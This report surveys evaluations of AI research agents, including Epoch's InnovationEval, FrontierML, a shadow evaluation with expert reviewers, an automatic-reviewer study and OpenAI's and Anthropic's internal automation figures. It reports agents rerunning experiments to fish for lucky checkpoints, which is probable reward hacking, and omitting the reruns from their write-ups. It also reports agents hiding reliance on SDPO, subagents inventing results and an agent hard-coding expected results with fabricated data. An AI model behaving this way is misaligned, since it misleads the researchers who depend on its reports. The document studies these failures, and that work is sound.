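Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. It claimed an improvement, but this came from repeated runs.

### How repeated runs turn luck into a gain

Two training runs with the same code and settings can end with different scores, because chance affects things such as the order of the examples and the answers the model generates. If an agent repeats a run many times and reports the best result, its score will rise even if its method does nothing.

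Suppose a useless method leaves the model's true accuracy at the baseline's 50%, and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. Suppose also that SDPO's real gain is five points:

| Near-identical runs | Expected best score | Apparent share of SDPO's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0% |
| 5 | 51.2 | 23% |
| 10 | 51.5 | 31% |
| 20 | 51.9 | 37% |

The best of ten runs beats the baseline's true score 99.9% of the time. With twenty runs, the useless method appears to achieve more than a third of SDPO's gain. A run also usually saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and choosing among them adds more chances of a lucky score.

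The advantage disappears when someone trains the selected version again, because its expected score on a fresh run is 50, the same as all the others. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the NanoGPT speedrun disappeared in this way when METR re-tested them.

Repeating runs is good practice if the researcher averages them. In the example, a method with 15% of SDPO's gain would be 0.75 points better than the baseline, and a single run of each could easily put them in the wrong order. With fifteen runs of each, the gain would be about twice the standard error of the difference, which would be about 0.37 points. If a run took 20 GPU-hours, those thirty runs would use 600 of the agent's 3,000 GPU-hours, leaving fewer for finding a larger improvement.

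Both agents started repeating runs when they struggled to make progress. The transcripts show they both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but they can't tell how far it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

### What the write-ups left out

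This was hard to learn from the agents' write-ups. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

The write-ups also made the methods look more original than they were. Both agents described in detail mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye don't consider the write-ups directly untrue; the problem was what the agents omitted.

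This kind of omission is harder to catch than some other forms of cheating. The judge that Rank and colleagues used could find contamination by reading an agent's code, but the code for a lucky run can be ordinary. To notice the omission, a reviewer needs a record of every run, including the unreported ones, and has to work out which were repeats.

Epoch's researchers had to check each result, which makes an agent less useful to a research team. Suppose an agent submits ten methods, only one of which works, and its write-ups claim success for all ten. A person then has to investigate all ten to find the one that works. An agent that honestly reported the nine failures would save most of that work, even if its research was no better.

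### Agents that already knew about SDPO

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch built the task but before it finished its write-up. Their more recent training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch tested them anyway, because their results show whether an agent can carry out a method it already knows. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

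| Agent | Access to SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain after corrections |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Highest score, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO and gave up; below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5 | Given the paper | Below SDPO |

Astra's method was a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO or that it was building on existing work, but it searched the starting code for "SDPO" while writing its version. Owen and Bye therefore attribute most of its score to memorisation.

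Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then presented a different change as its main new idea, though that change contributed little to its score.

Astra's score is therefore poor evidence that newer models have become better at inventing methods. It might look like progress on a chart of InnovationEval scores over time, but much of the difference would come from Astra having been exposed to the answer. Owen and Bye do believe that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

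### Having an idea and carrying it out

Giving the agents SDPO didn't solve their problem, so they must have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. The experiment with Fable 5 is the cleanest evidence for this because it used the same model as the main test. Astra and Sol differ in both what they knew and their general ability, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

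An agent has to both think of a good idea and make it work, so the two success rates multiply. Suppose an agent thinks of an idea as good as SDPO in 20% of its runs and can make such an idea work 30% of the time. Without help, it succeeds in 6% of runs. If someone always supplies the idea, it succeeds in 30%, which is a large improvement, but it still usually fails. If it executed perfectly but its ideas were no better, it would succeed in only 20%.

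Poor execution can also look like a shortage of ideas. When a first experiment fails, an agent has to decide whether the idea is bad or the code has a bug. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that is known to work. An agent that had thought of a similar method itself would have had even less reason to persist, because it would have had no published evidence that the method worked. It might have switched to a safer idea, leaving no trace of the better one in its final submission. The low scores in the main test therefore don't measure how often the agents had promising ideas.

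Earlier results support part of this account. The 2025 speedrun agents did not reproduce most of the next record's gain even with detailed hints, and Grok 4.5 discarded a useful technique because of its own bugs. Anthropic's alignment agents were much better at testing and revising, but their training runs were short enough that they could tolerate most attempts failing.

Agents that knew about SDPO may have fallen short for other reasons too. Epoch asked for a novel technique, so a model that remembered SDPO had some reason not to copy it faithfully. This could help explain why Astra implemented only part of it and left out its name. Papers also rarely include everything needed to reproduce their results, because researchers choose many settings by trial and error and don't report all of them.

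A human comparison would help explain why the agents fell short of the published gain. Experienced engineers could attempt the same task with the SDPO paper, the same starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours. If most of them matched the gain easily, the agents' failure would be clear evidence of weak execution. But some engineers might also fall short, and if most did, the result would be better evidence of how hard the paper is to reproduce.

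### What one target paper cannot show

SDPO is a demanding human reference for the agents because Epoch selected a method that had worked. Nobody knows how many other researchers were trying to improve on the same kind of baseline in 2025, or how many of them found nothing worth publishing. An average researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same literature might also have scored close to zero.

The method also seems to have been better than most. Within about four months of its publication, *Restoring the Sweet Spot* and *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* had both built on it, and many papers never have that much influence. An agent that can't match SDPO might still match the modest improvements that make up much of the published literature. Sol's small gain doesn't show whether agents can do this, because its method was largely copied.

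Using a single paper as the target also tests only one kind of problem. SDPO's central idea is a new way of using feedback. Another paper's gain might come from better training data or a change in the model's architecture, and agents might find one of those much easier. We therefore can't tell from one target whether the 15% is typical.

More target papers would help, and Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat the test. But a paper becomes less useful as a target once models have trained on it, and SDPO had probably entered the training data of leading models before Epoch finished writing up its results. Later versions of the test will therefore need newer papers. If scores then rise, the models may have improved or the new papers may be easier to match. Running an older model on each new set of papers would help distinguish between these explanations.

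*ResearchGym* has a similar design but uses five papers, all selected by major conferences for special presentation, and divides them into 39 smaller tasks. Agents receive the data, scoring code and earlier methods from each paper's repository, but not the paper's own method. In the main evaluation, an agent beat the earlier methods in only one of 15 attempts. That February 2026 result predates the models in Epoch's test, but it suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to SDPO.

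### FrontierML: research without a visible score

In most of the tests so far, agents could measure their progress with the same kind of score that determined their final result. Researchers often have to work out for themselves what to measure. FrontierML, a benchmark that the startup Synthetic Sciences presented on 19 November 2026, tests whether agents can also work this out.

According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), a news article, the benchmark has 25 open problems in machine learning, including some in reinforcement learning, self-distillation, and pre-training language models without backpropagation (the standard method for calculating how each of a model's weights should change). An agent has 12 hours on each problem and can use H100s, tools for generating data, and collections of papers and datasets. It doesn't see the criteria for the final evaluation, so it has to design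 its own measurements and decide how much to trust them.

This makes lucky runs a problem for the agent itself. If it picks whichever of twenty near-identical runs scores best on its own measure, that run will probably score lower in the final evaluation, and the agent will have wasted most of its time.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score of the five models tested, at 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No model reached the benchmark's "high-performance" level on any of the 25 problems. The scores are normalised to a common scale, but Radar Digital reports no human attempts and does not explain what a score of 1 represents, so 0.523 cannot be read as 52% of the way to a human expert.

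The results are therefore more useful for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with people. They also don't separate ideas from execution. The agents could read research papers during the task, and SDPO is a self-distillation method, so some may have been adapting published solutions. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the problems with complete records of what the agents did, so other researchers could check how often this happened.

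### Building a reinforcement-learning pipeline

Agents have done much better when the task was to build a training system from known methods. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built software throughout Singularity-Bench. One of the benchmark's tasks is to train a language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to work as a coding agent using only reinforcement learning. The agent doing the training has 12 hours on four GB300 GPUs, or 48 GPU-hours.

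Zhou and colleagues provide only a minimal reinforcement learning framework. The agent has to build a system in which the model being trained issues a command, a sandbox runs it, and the output goes back to the model. This repeats until the attempt ends, and then a program checks the result and calculates the reward. If any step fails, the model may learn nothing or learn the wrong thing.

Training uses 655 tasks. The final score is the average success rate on two other sets: 73 tasks that the agent can use to check its progress, and 100 software-repair tasks that it never sees. An agent that picked a checkpoint that scored well by chance could raise its result on the first set, but would gain little on the second.

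The human baseline is an existing training recipe that Zhou and colleagues adapted to the agents' conditions. They replaced the software through which the trained model works with the version the agents had to use, and switched off an additional training objective that the agents weren't allowed to use. These changes make the comparison fairer, but they mean the baseline isn't quite the system its designers chose.

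Opus 5.5's success here seems at odds with the failure of Epoch's agents to implement SDPO even when they knew how it worked. This may be partly because Opus 5.5 is a newer model than Fable 5. The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can detect faults. A broken pipeline often crashes or produces no reward, and an agent can fix such faults one at a time. In InnovationEval, the baseline already worked. An agent that made a subtle mistake in implementing a new method could score slightly below the baseline and not easily tell whether the method, the code or chance was responsible.

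## Research questions judged by the experts who worked on them

In nearly all the comparisons so far, a program scored what the agent produced. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers, neither of which has an automatic score. Those papers' authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both results.

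### Why the original authors act as reviewers

Kirgis and colleagues call the design a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing its methods or findings. The original authors have spent months on the question, so they can tell whether the agent made progress. Since their findings are not yet online or in any model's training data, the agent can't reproduce them from memory, as GPT-6 Astra probably did with SDPO.

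The usual alternative is to submit an agent's paper to a conference for anonymous peer review. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer review is noisy. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also generate many papers at low cost, submit them all, and announce only the successes.

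### Two questions, six days and $3,000

Both original papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about the personas of language models, which are stable patterns of behaviour such as formality or caution. Developers can control these through the prompt or through activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs. The agent had to find out whether changing the model's weights could control personas instead, and whether it could adjust several traits independently and combine them. It also had to test whether a trait affected behaviour the agent had not directly trained. David Africa of the UK government's AI Security Institute reviewed the result.

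The second question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about data in tables. It reads a set of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training, but its accuracy can fall without warning if the new rows differ from the examples. Suppose a hospital starts treating older patients. The model may still predict their outcomes well, or it may start making mistakes. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only if the model starts making mistakes. The alarm had to work without the correct answers and make use of a distinctive feature of this kind of model. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed this one.

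Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 for model use, credits for renting GPUs, a Linux machine and full access to the web. Each could also hand work to subagents, copies of itself with their own context. One subagent reviewed drafts and saw only the finished paper, and the agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising methods, and helped choose budgets large enough to answer them.

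People stepped in three times. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the drafts were so hard to understand.

### The verdicts

| | Persona paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
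| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Africa found the agent's choice of traits, measures and training data hard to justify. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so a high score might show only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. The agent also acknowledged in its main result that changing the weights worked no better than activation steering when both had the same capacity. Africa asked what anyone could do with the new method that they couldn't already do.

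Nguyen objected most strongly to the agent's reasoning. The agent had tried several signals from inside TabPFN, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could help. He called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

The agent proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions and beat two published detectors on artificial changes to the data. Nguyen thought it largely repeated earlier work. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a harmful change a higher alarm score than a harmless one, also fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

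Both reviewers complained about the writing. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

### Good engineering and poor judgement

The agents did almost all of the engineering by themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. That happened only once, with the scaffold bug.

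Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Each also thought a minor result was interesting. For example, the persona agent reported that training a model on the style of harmful advice alone did not make it behave badly in other ways. Africa suspected that this was partly because the training sets were small.

The agents also reported their work fairly honestly. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent caught every case before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden experiments to make its conclusions look stronger. By contrast, both agents in Epoch's test left important facts out of their write-ups.

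The agents' most damaging mistakes were in their choice of evidence. They tested promising ideas on small artificial or hand-written datasets and dropped the ones that failed. Small experiments often miss real effects. If six ideas all work but each test has a 30% chance of detecting it, an agent that tests each idea once will reject about four of them on average, and has a 12% chance of rejecting all six. The agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so dropping ideas this way left them with the weakest ones.

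### One run from start to finish

The detector run shows how the agent got stuck:

1. In its first 14 hours, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all. It had more than 100 hours left.
2. It decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It committed to this conclusion about 40 hours earlier than planned.
3. Four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent fixed them.
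4. It sent a first draft to the AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of review and revision. Each round ended in a "Weak Reject".
5. A repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.
6. It declared the work finished with 3.5 hours left. After receiving the extra day, it revised the paper and submitted it two hours early, with another "Weak Reject".

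By then it had spent $1,235 of its $3,000, going by figures from the trade publication R&D World.

The AI reviews raised many of the faults that Nguyen later found, including that the failure of a few signals did not show that all others would fail. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It never resumed the search for a detector, although it could have given the task to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. It had abandoned its ideas too quickly and then held on to the negative result for too long.

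One reason may be that the reviews listed serious faults alongside many small ones, and the agent gave them similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The task may also have contributed, because it required a paper and didn't let the agent report failure.

The persona run went wrong in a similar way. The agent planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours, but stopped exploring after five hours because the first method had produced some positive results. It later gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned its main claim. This comparison was careful science, but by then the agent had little else to report. The run cost $1,130.

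### How far a better setup might help

Kirgis and colleagues tried several ways to improve the agents' work. In trial runs without reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote even worse papers. Setting its reasoning to extra high improved its reading and its papers, but the main failures remained. The team also told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, though a subagent could waive the rule. They then gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of the trial runs and asked it to improve the scaffold. Like the agents in their research, it relied on single observations, and it rewrote many rules because of them.

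The agents ignored the rules on exploration time and paper length, and one never used its $60 credit for the best reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of such instructions as the scaffold compressed their context. These failures look fairly easy to fix, because a program can count pages or block writing until the 48 hours are over. A rule that makes an agent recognise weak evidence is much harder to write.

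The scaffold bug is another possible cause. It forced 14 restarts in the detector run and five in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since both runs failed in the same ways. The detector run had more restarts and scored lower, but two runs on different questions aren't enough to show whether the restarts lowered the score.

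To check whether OpenClaw was responsible, the team gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. If Sol stopped early, the scaffold restarted it with a new AI review, much like the reprompting that raised GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

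Kirgis and colleagues write that Sol also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution, but they report no expert score for this run. Sol did find and use a real dataset whose contents had shifted, which the first agent did only at the end. Preventing early stopping was not enough, because Sol mismanaged its budget in a different way.

Eight of the twelve surveyed collaborators thought a stronger scaffold might fix this kind of failure, and three were sure it would. An outside expert cited in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, thinks tighter guardrails could solve part of the problem. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a scaffold that uses experimental evidence to decide whether to continue, revise or stop. The scaffold had 5 recorded faults, compared with 11 to 27 for rival systems, but its developers ran that comparison themselves,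 and an agent can avoid faults without choosing a worthwhile experiment.

Nobody tested what human steering would add, but it could plausibly help a lot. Nguyen already knew from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, and could have told it so on the first day. Africa noticed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". An hour of advice at that point might have helped the agent more than the $1,870 it left unspent. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that, in another system, the one or two sentences setting the research area changed the kind of research the agent did. If an expert advised the agent, though, the result would measure the expert and agent together.

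### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and both came from the same kind of research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the agent's. Africa added that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a comment he said he would leave out of a real review.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were so poor that bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict. The AI reviewers, which had no competing paper, made many of the same criticisms, and readers can check the papers' length themselves. The team has released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work, but it is withholding one agent's paper and detailed logs until the original paper is public.

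The team could also be biased. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and his colleague Arvind Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI self-improvement. They recruited collaborators with different views, some of whom attribute the agents' failures to faulty reasoning rather than a lack of creativity.

The comparison with people is also unequal, because the original authors had months and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues point out that each agent had to answer only one question from a larger paper, and that the two Claude agents left over half of their model budget unspent. The unspent budget is good evidence that money did not hold those agents back. But it doesn't show how researchers new to the question would have done in six days, and some of them would surely have received a rejection too.

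*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, using a much larger sample of 152 papers selected for talks at ICLR, another major AI conference. Agents given comparable background often failed to arrive at the human authors' key decisions. However, the study measures similarity to people, and an agent could make a different decision that is just as good.

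If the findings hold up, they limit how much agents can speed up research overall. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point with Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. If engineering takes 60% of a project and judgement takes 40%, making the engineering 100 times as fast would make the whole project only about 2.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.406). They also note that some kinds of progress, such as making AI systems more efficient, may depend much less on such judgement.

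### What an automatic reviewer missed

Expert reviews are slow, so an AI reviewer would be a convenient replacement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested one on 117 papers by three agents, which chose their own research questions within 13 computer science topics. The human baseline was 200 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected.

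The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored all of these papers from the text alone. The three agents then reviewed every agent-written paper again, this time with access to its code, logs and results:

| Who wrote the papers | Score from the text alone | Score with code and results | Papers that contradict their own files | Experiments too limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, accepted by ICLR | 5.59 | – | – | – |
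| People, rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | – | – | – |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

Judged on their text alone, Claude Code's papers seem about as good as the average human submission, which would score 5.42 given ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%. But the automatic reviewer is poor at separating good papers from bad ones. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, whereas ICLR's human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart. Its written recommendations were also less favourable to the agents than its scores. Zhang and colleagues read them as supporting acceptance for 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected, but only 41% of Claude Code's papers.

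Access to the files revealed faults that were not apparent from the papers' text. One Claude Code paper claimed to have tested 87 programs, but its files supported only 20. In a Kimi Code paper, the agent had written the expected results into the code and generated data to fit them. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports similar misconduct by two other research agents. The computer scientist Nihar Shah said finding it took "a lot of sleuthing". EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a later test of nine agents in which 114 of 135 papers had such defects.

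Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. The highest average score in the second review was 6, below the 8 that the reviewers' instructions required for acceptance. These scores are uncertain, because the reviewers were agents and differed widely in strictness. Codex gave an average of 2.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. No human paper went through the second review, so nobody knows how far human scores would have fallen. The figures for contradictions and limited experiments are more reliable, because the researchers checked them by hand.

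Unlike Claude Code, the Opus 4.8 agents in the shadow evaluation did not have a problem with inventing results. They ran on a newer model, had far more time, and followed an instruction to double-check their subagents' work. Honest reporting may therefore be easier to achieve than good judgement about what to test.

To test whether more computing power would help, Zhang and colleagues also had Codex repeat the eight topics that needed a GPU, using H100s instead of a less powerful RTX A6000. Its average score in the second review fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26, with three topics improving, one staying the same and four getting worse. Faster hardware alone did not help Codex, which tended to plan small studies anyway. A second GPU had similarly done little for GPT-4o on MLE-bench.

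## Everyday research tasks inside OpenAI

The agents in the shadow evaluation had to produce a whole paper. Researchers also spend a lot of time on smaller jobs, such as watching a training run or working out why a script keeps crashing. OpenAI has measured how often agents can do these jobs for its own staff. In October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

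The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI had explained how it makes such measurements.

### What counts as a success

The tasks come from researchers' ordinary work, so nobody designed them as a test. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. In September, it described using an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines what other agents did and sorts the results. The measurement depends on four judgements:

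1. **What the researcher asked for.** OpenAI sorts the work using a scheme from Epoch AI with six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.
2. **How long a person would take.** This estimate stands in for difficulty. Nobody times a person doing the task.
3. **Whether the agent succeeded.** OpenAI includes only tasks for which it can find out what happened, and leaves out uncertain cases.
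4. **Whether a person had to step in.** The November success rates include only tasks that agents completed without help.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a training run slowed down overnight, a job that might take a person three hours. If the agent finds a faulty machine and replacing it fixes the problem, the agent has succeeded without help. If the researcher had to suggest checking the machines, the agent has succeeded with help. If the run ends before anyone confirms the cause, the task counts as neither a success nor a failure.

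Leaving out uncertain cases could make agents look better than they are. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and agents complete 30 of them, for a success rate of 50%. If they complete only eight of the other 40, their true rate across all 100 is 38%. Tasks that call for judgement, such as choosing the next experiment, are probably the hardest to label as successes or failures.

### The trend, and how often people stepped in

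| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were completing the longer tasks more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March. They still failed or needed help on most tasks in both groups.

According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was also true in March, agents completed more than 26% of these tasks in total, including the 13% they completed alone. This is a rough estimate because OpenAI updated its method between the two reports.

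OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day because the definition allows for human direction, but that rate means such an "intern" can still need a lot of supervision.

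### Why some kinds of work are easier

Success varied much more between kinds of work than between the two time bands. The table combines OpenAI's main examples with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
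|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models and delivers their answers | 25% |

Some of these categories are broader than others, and some may overlap. The tasks may differ in length, since answering a question often takes less time than building a training environment.

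One likely reason for the differences is that some tasks require more steps to go right. Launching a run, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for Luna, involves several. An agent that gets each of four steps right 79% of the time will complete all four only 39% of the time (0.79^4). That is close to the 35% for launching runs, even though each step is no harder than monitoring. Monitoring may also be easy because most runs are presumably healthy most of the time, so an agent that reports no problem will usually be right.

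The low rate for inference and serving code is more surprising, because agents wrote faster kernels than experts in RE-Bench, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat human-built software in Singularity-Bench. But those tasks were self-contained and had a clear score. Code for OpenAI's own systems has to work with a lot of existing software, and other engineers have to be able to maintain it. Researchers may also have given agents mainly the hard problems.

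Evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier's judgement also suggests that agents are good at answering technical questions. OpenAI reports fewer posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for help, and it knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over those questions. Several teams saw fewer people at their troubleshooting office hours, and one stopped holding them. Researchers seem to be asking agents for help they used to get from colleagues.

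### How a changing mix of tasks affects the average

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks a month, some to monitor training runs and some to write code:

| Situation | Monitoring tasks | Coding tasks | Success at monitoring | Success at coding | Overall success |
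|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 50 | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Same agent, more monitoring | 80 | 20 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Same agent, more coding | 20 | 80 | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Better agent, more coding | 20 | 80 | 90% | 40% | 50% |

The same agent can score from 40% to 70% depending on the tasks people give it. In the last row, the agent has improved at both kinds of work, but its overall success rate is lower than in the first month because researchers now trust it with more of the hard tasks.

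Both changes seem to have happened at OpenAI. Monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November, were among the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August, which would raise the average success rate. Over the same period, researchers also delegated more high-level and longer tasks, which could lower it. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, so the October tasks may be quite different from the March ones.

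A change in the mix of work probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. The lowest success rate in the table is 25%, so if the rate for each kind of work had been the same all year, no mix of those kinds could have produced March's 23%. This suggests that agents also improved, but it doesn't prove it, because the table may leave out harder kinds of work, its rates may cover tasks of different lengths, and researchers may have learned to choose easier tasks of the same kind or to explain them better.

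Anthropic's training-code test avoids the problem of changing delegation, because every model starts from the same code.

### What an hour of human work means

The time estimates are uncertain too. METR's outside contractors showed that people new to a codebase can be many times slower than its maintainers. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher half an hour might therefore take a capable newcomer half a day. If the estimates are too high, the two-to-four-hour band will include many shorter tasks, and agents will seem able to handle longer work than they can.

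The same problem affects comparisons with benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates the length of the longest tasks that agents complete at least 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for similar data from Google, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark. Naam concludes that real research is much messier than benchmark tasks and that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what agents can do.

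Part of this difference comes from whose time is measured. Naam acknowledges that METR timed generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Real requests can also be unclear or impossible. If 10% of requests can't be met, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for such requests and for faults in the agents' tools, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. His comparison is good evidence that benchmark times don't carry over directly to everyday work, but weaker evidence about how agents compare with people, who would also fail at some of these requests.

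### Where researchers think they are still better

OpenAI's researchers told the company that they are still better than agents at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some said that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people have to check closely before using it in larger experiments. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Kirgis and colleagues similarly found that agents handled the engineering well but chose their experiments badly.

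OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring again credited only people, but some who worked on pre-training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had supplied key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

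These accounts depend on memory, and it can be hard to tell who first had an idea in a long conversation. They are still some of the most direct evidence that agents contributed to the ideas behind a leading model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

OpenAI's closest comparison of agents with a person is a small poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred its latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The engineer would have had much older tools, and researchers might value an agent's speed or constant availability more than the quality of its work. A separate survey asked 101 staff about hypothetical trades. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's people to keep access to leading coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of computing power.

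### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built this R&D Automation Index from Slack messages and other records of its work. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without people.

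Claude "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it can complete most of the task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. None was at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, solve it, and test and deploy the solution by itself. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives an example in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

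The index weights tasks by human working time, so a nine-hour task counts nine times as much as a one-hour task. If Claude led only the one-hour task, it would lead half of the tasks but 10% of the work.

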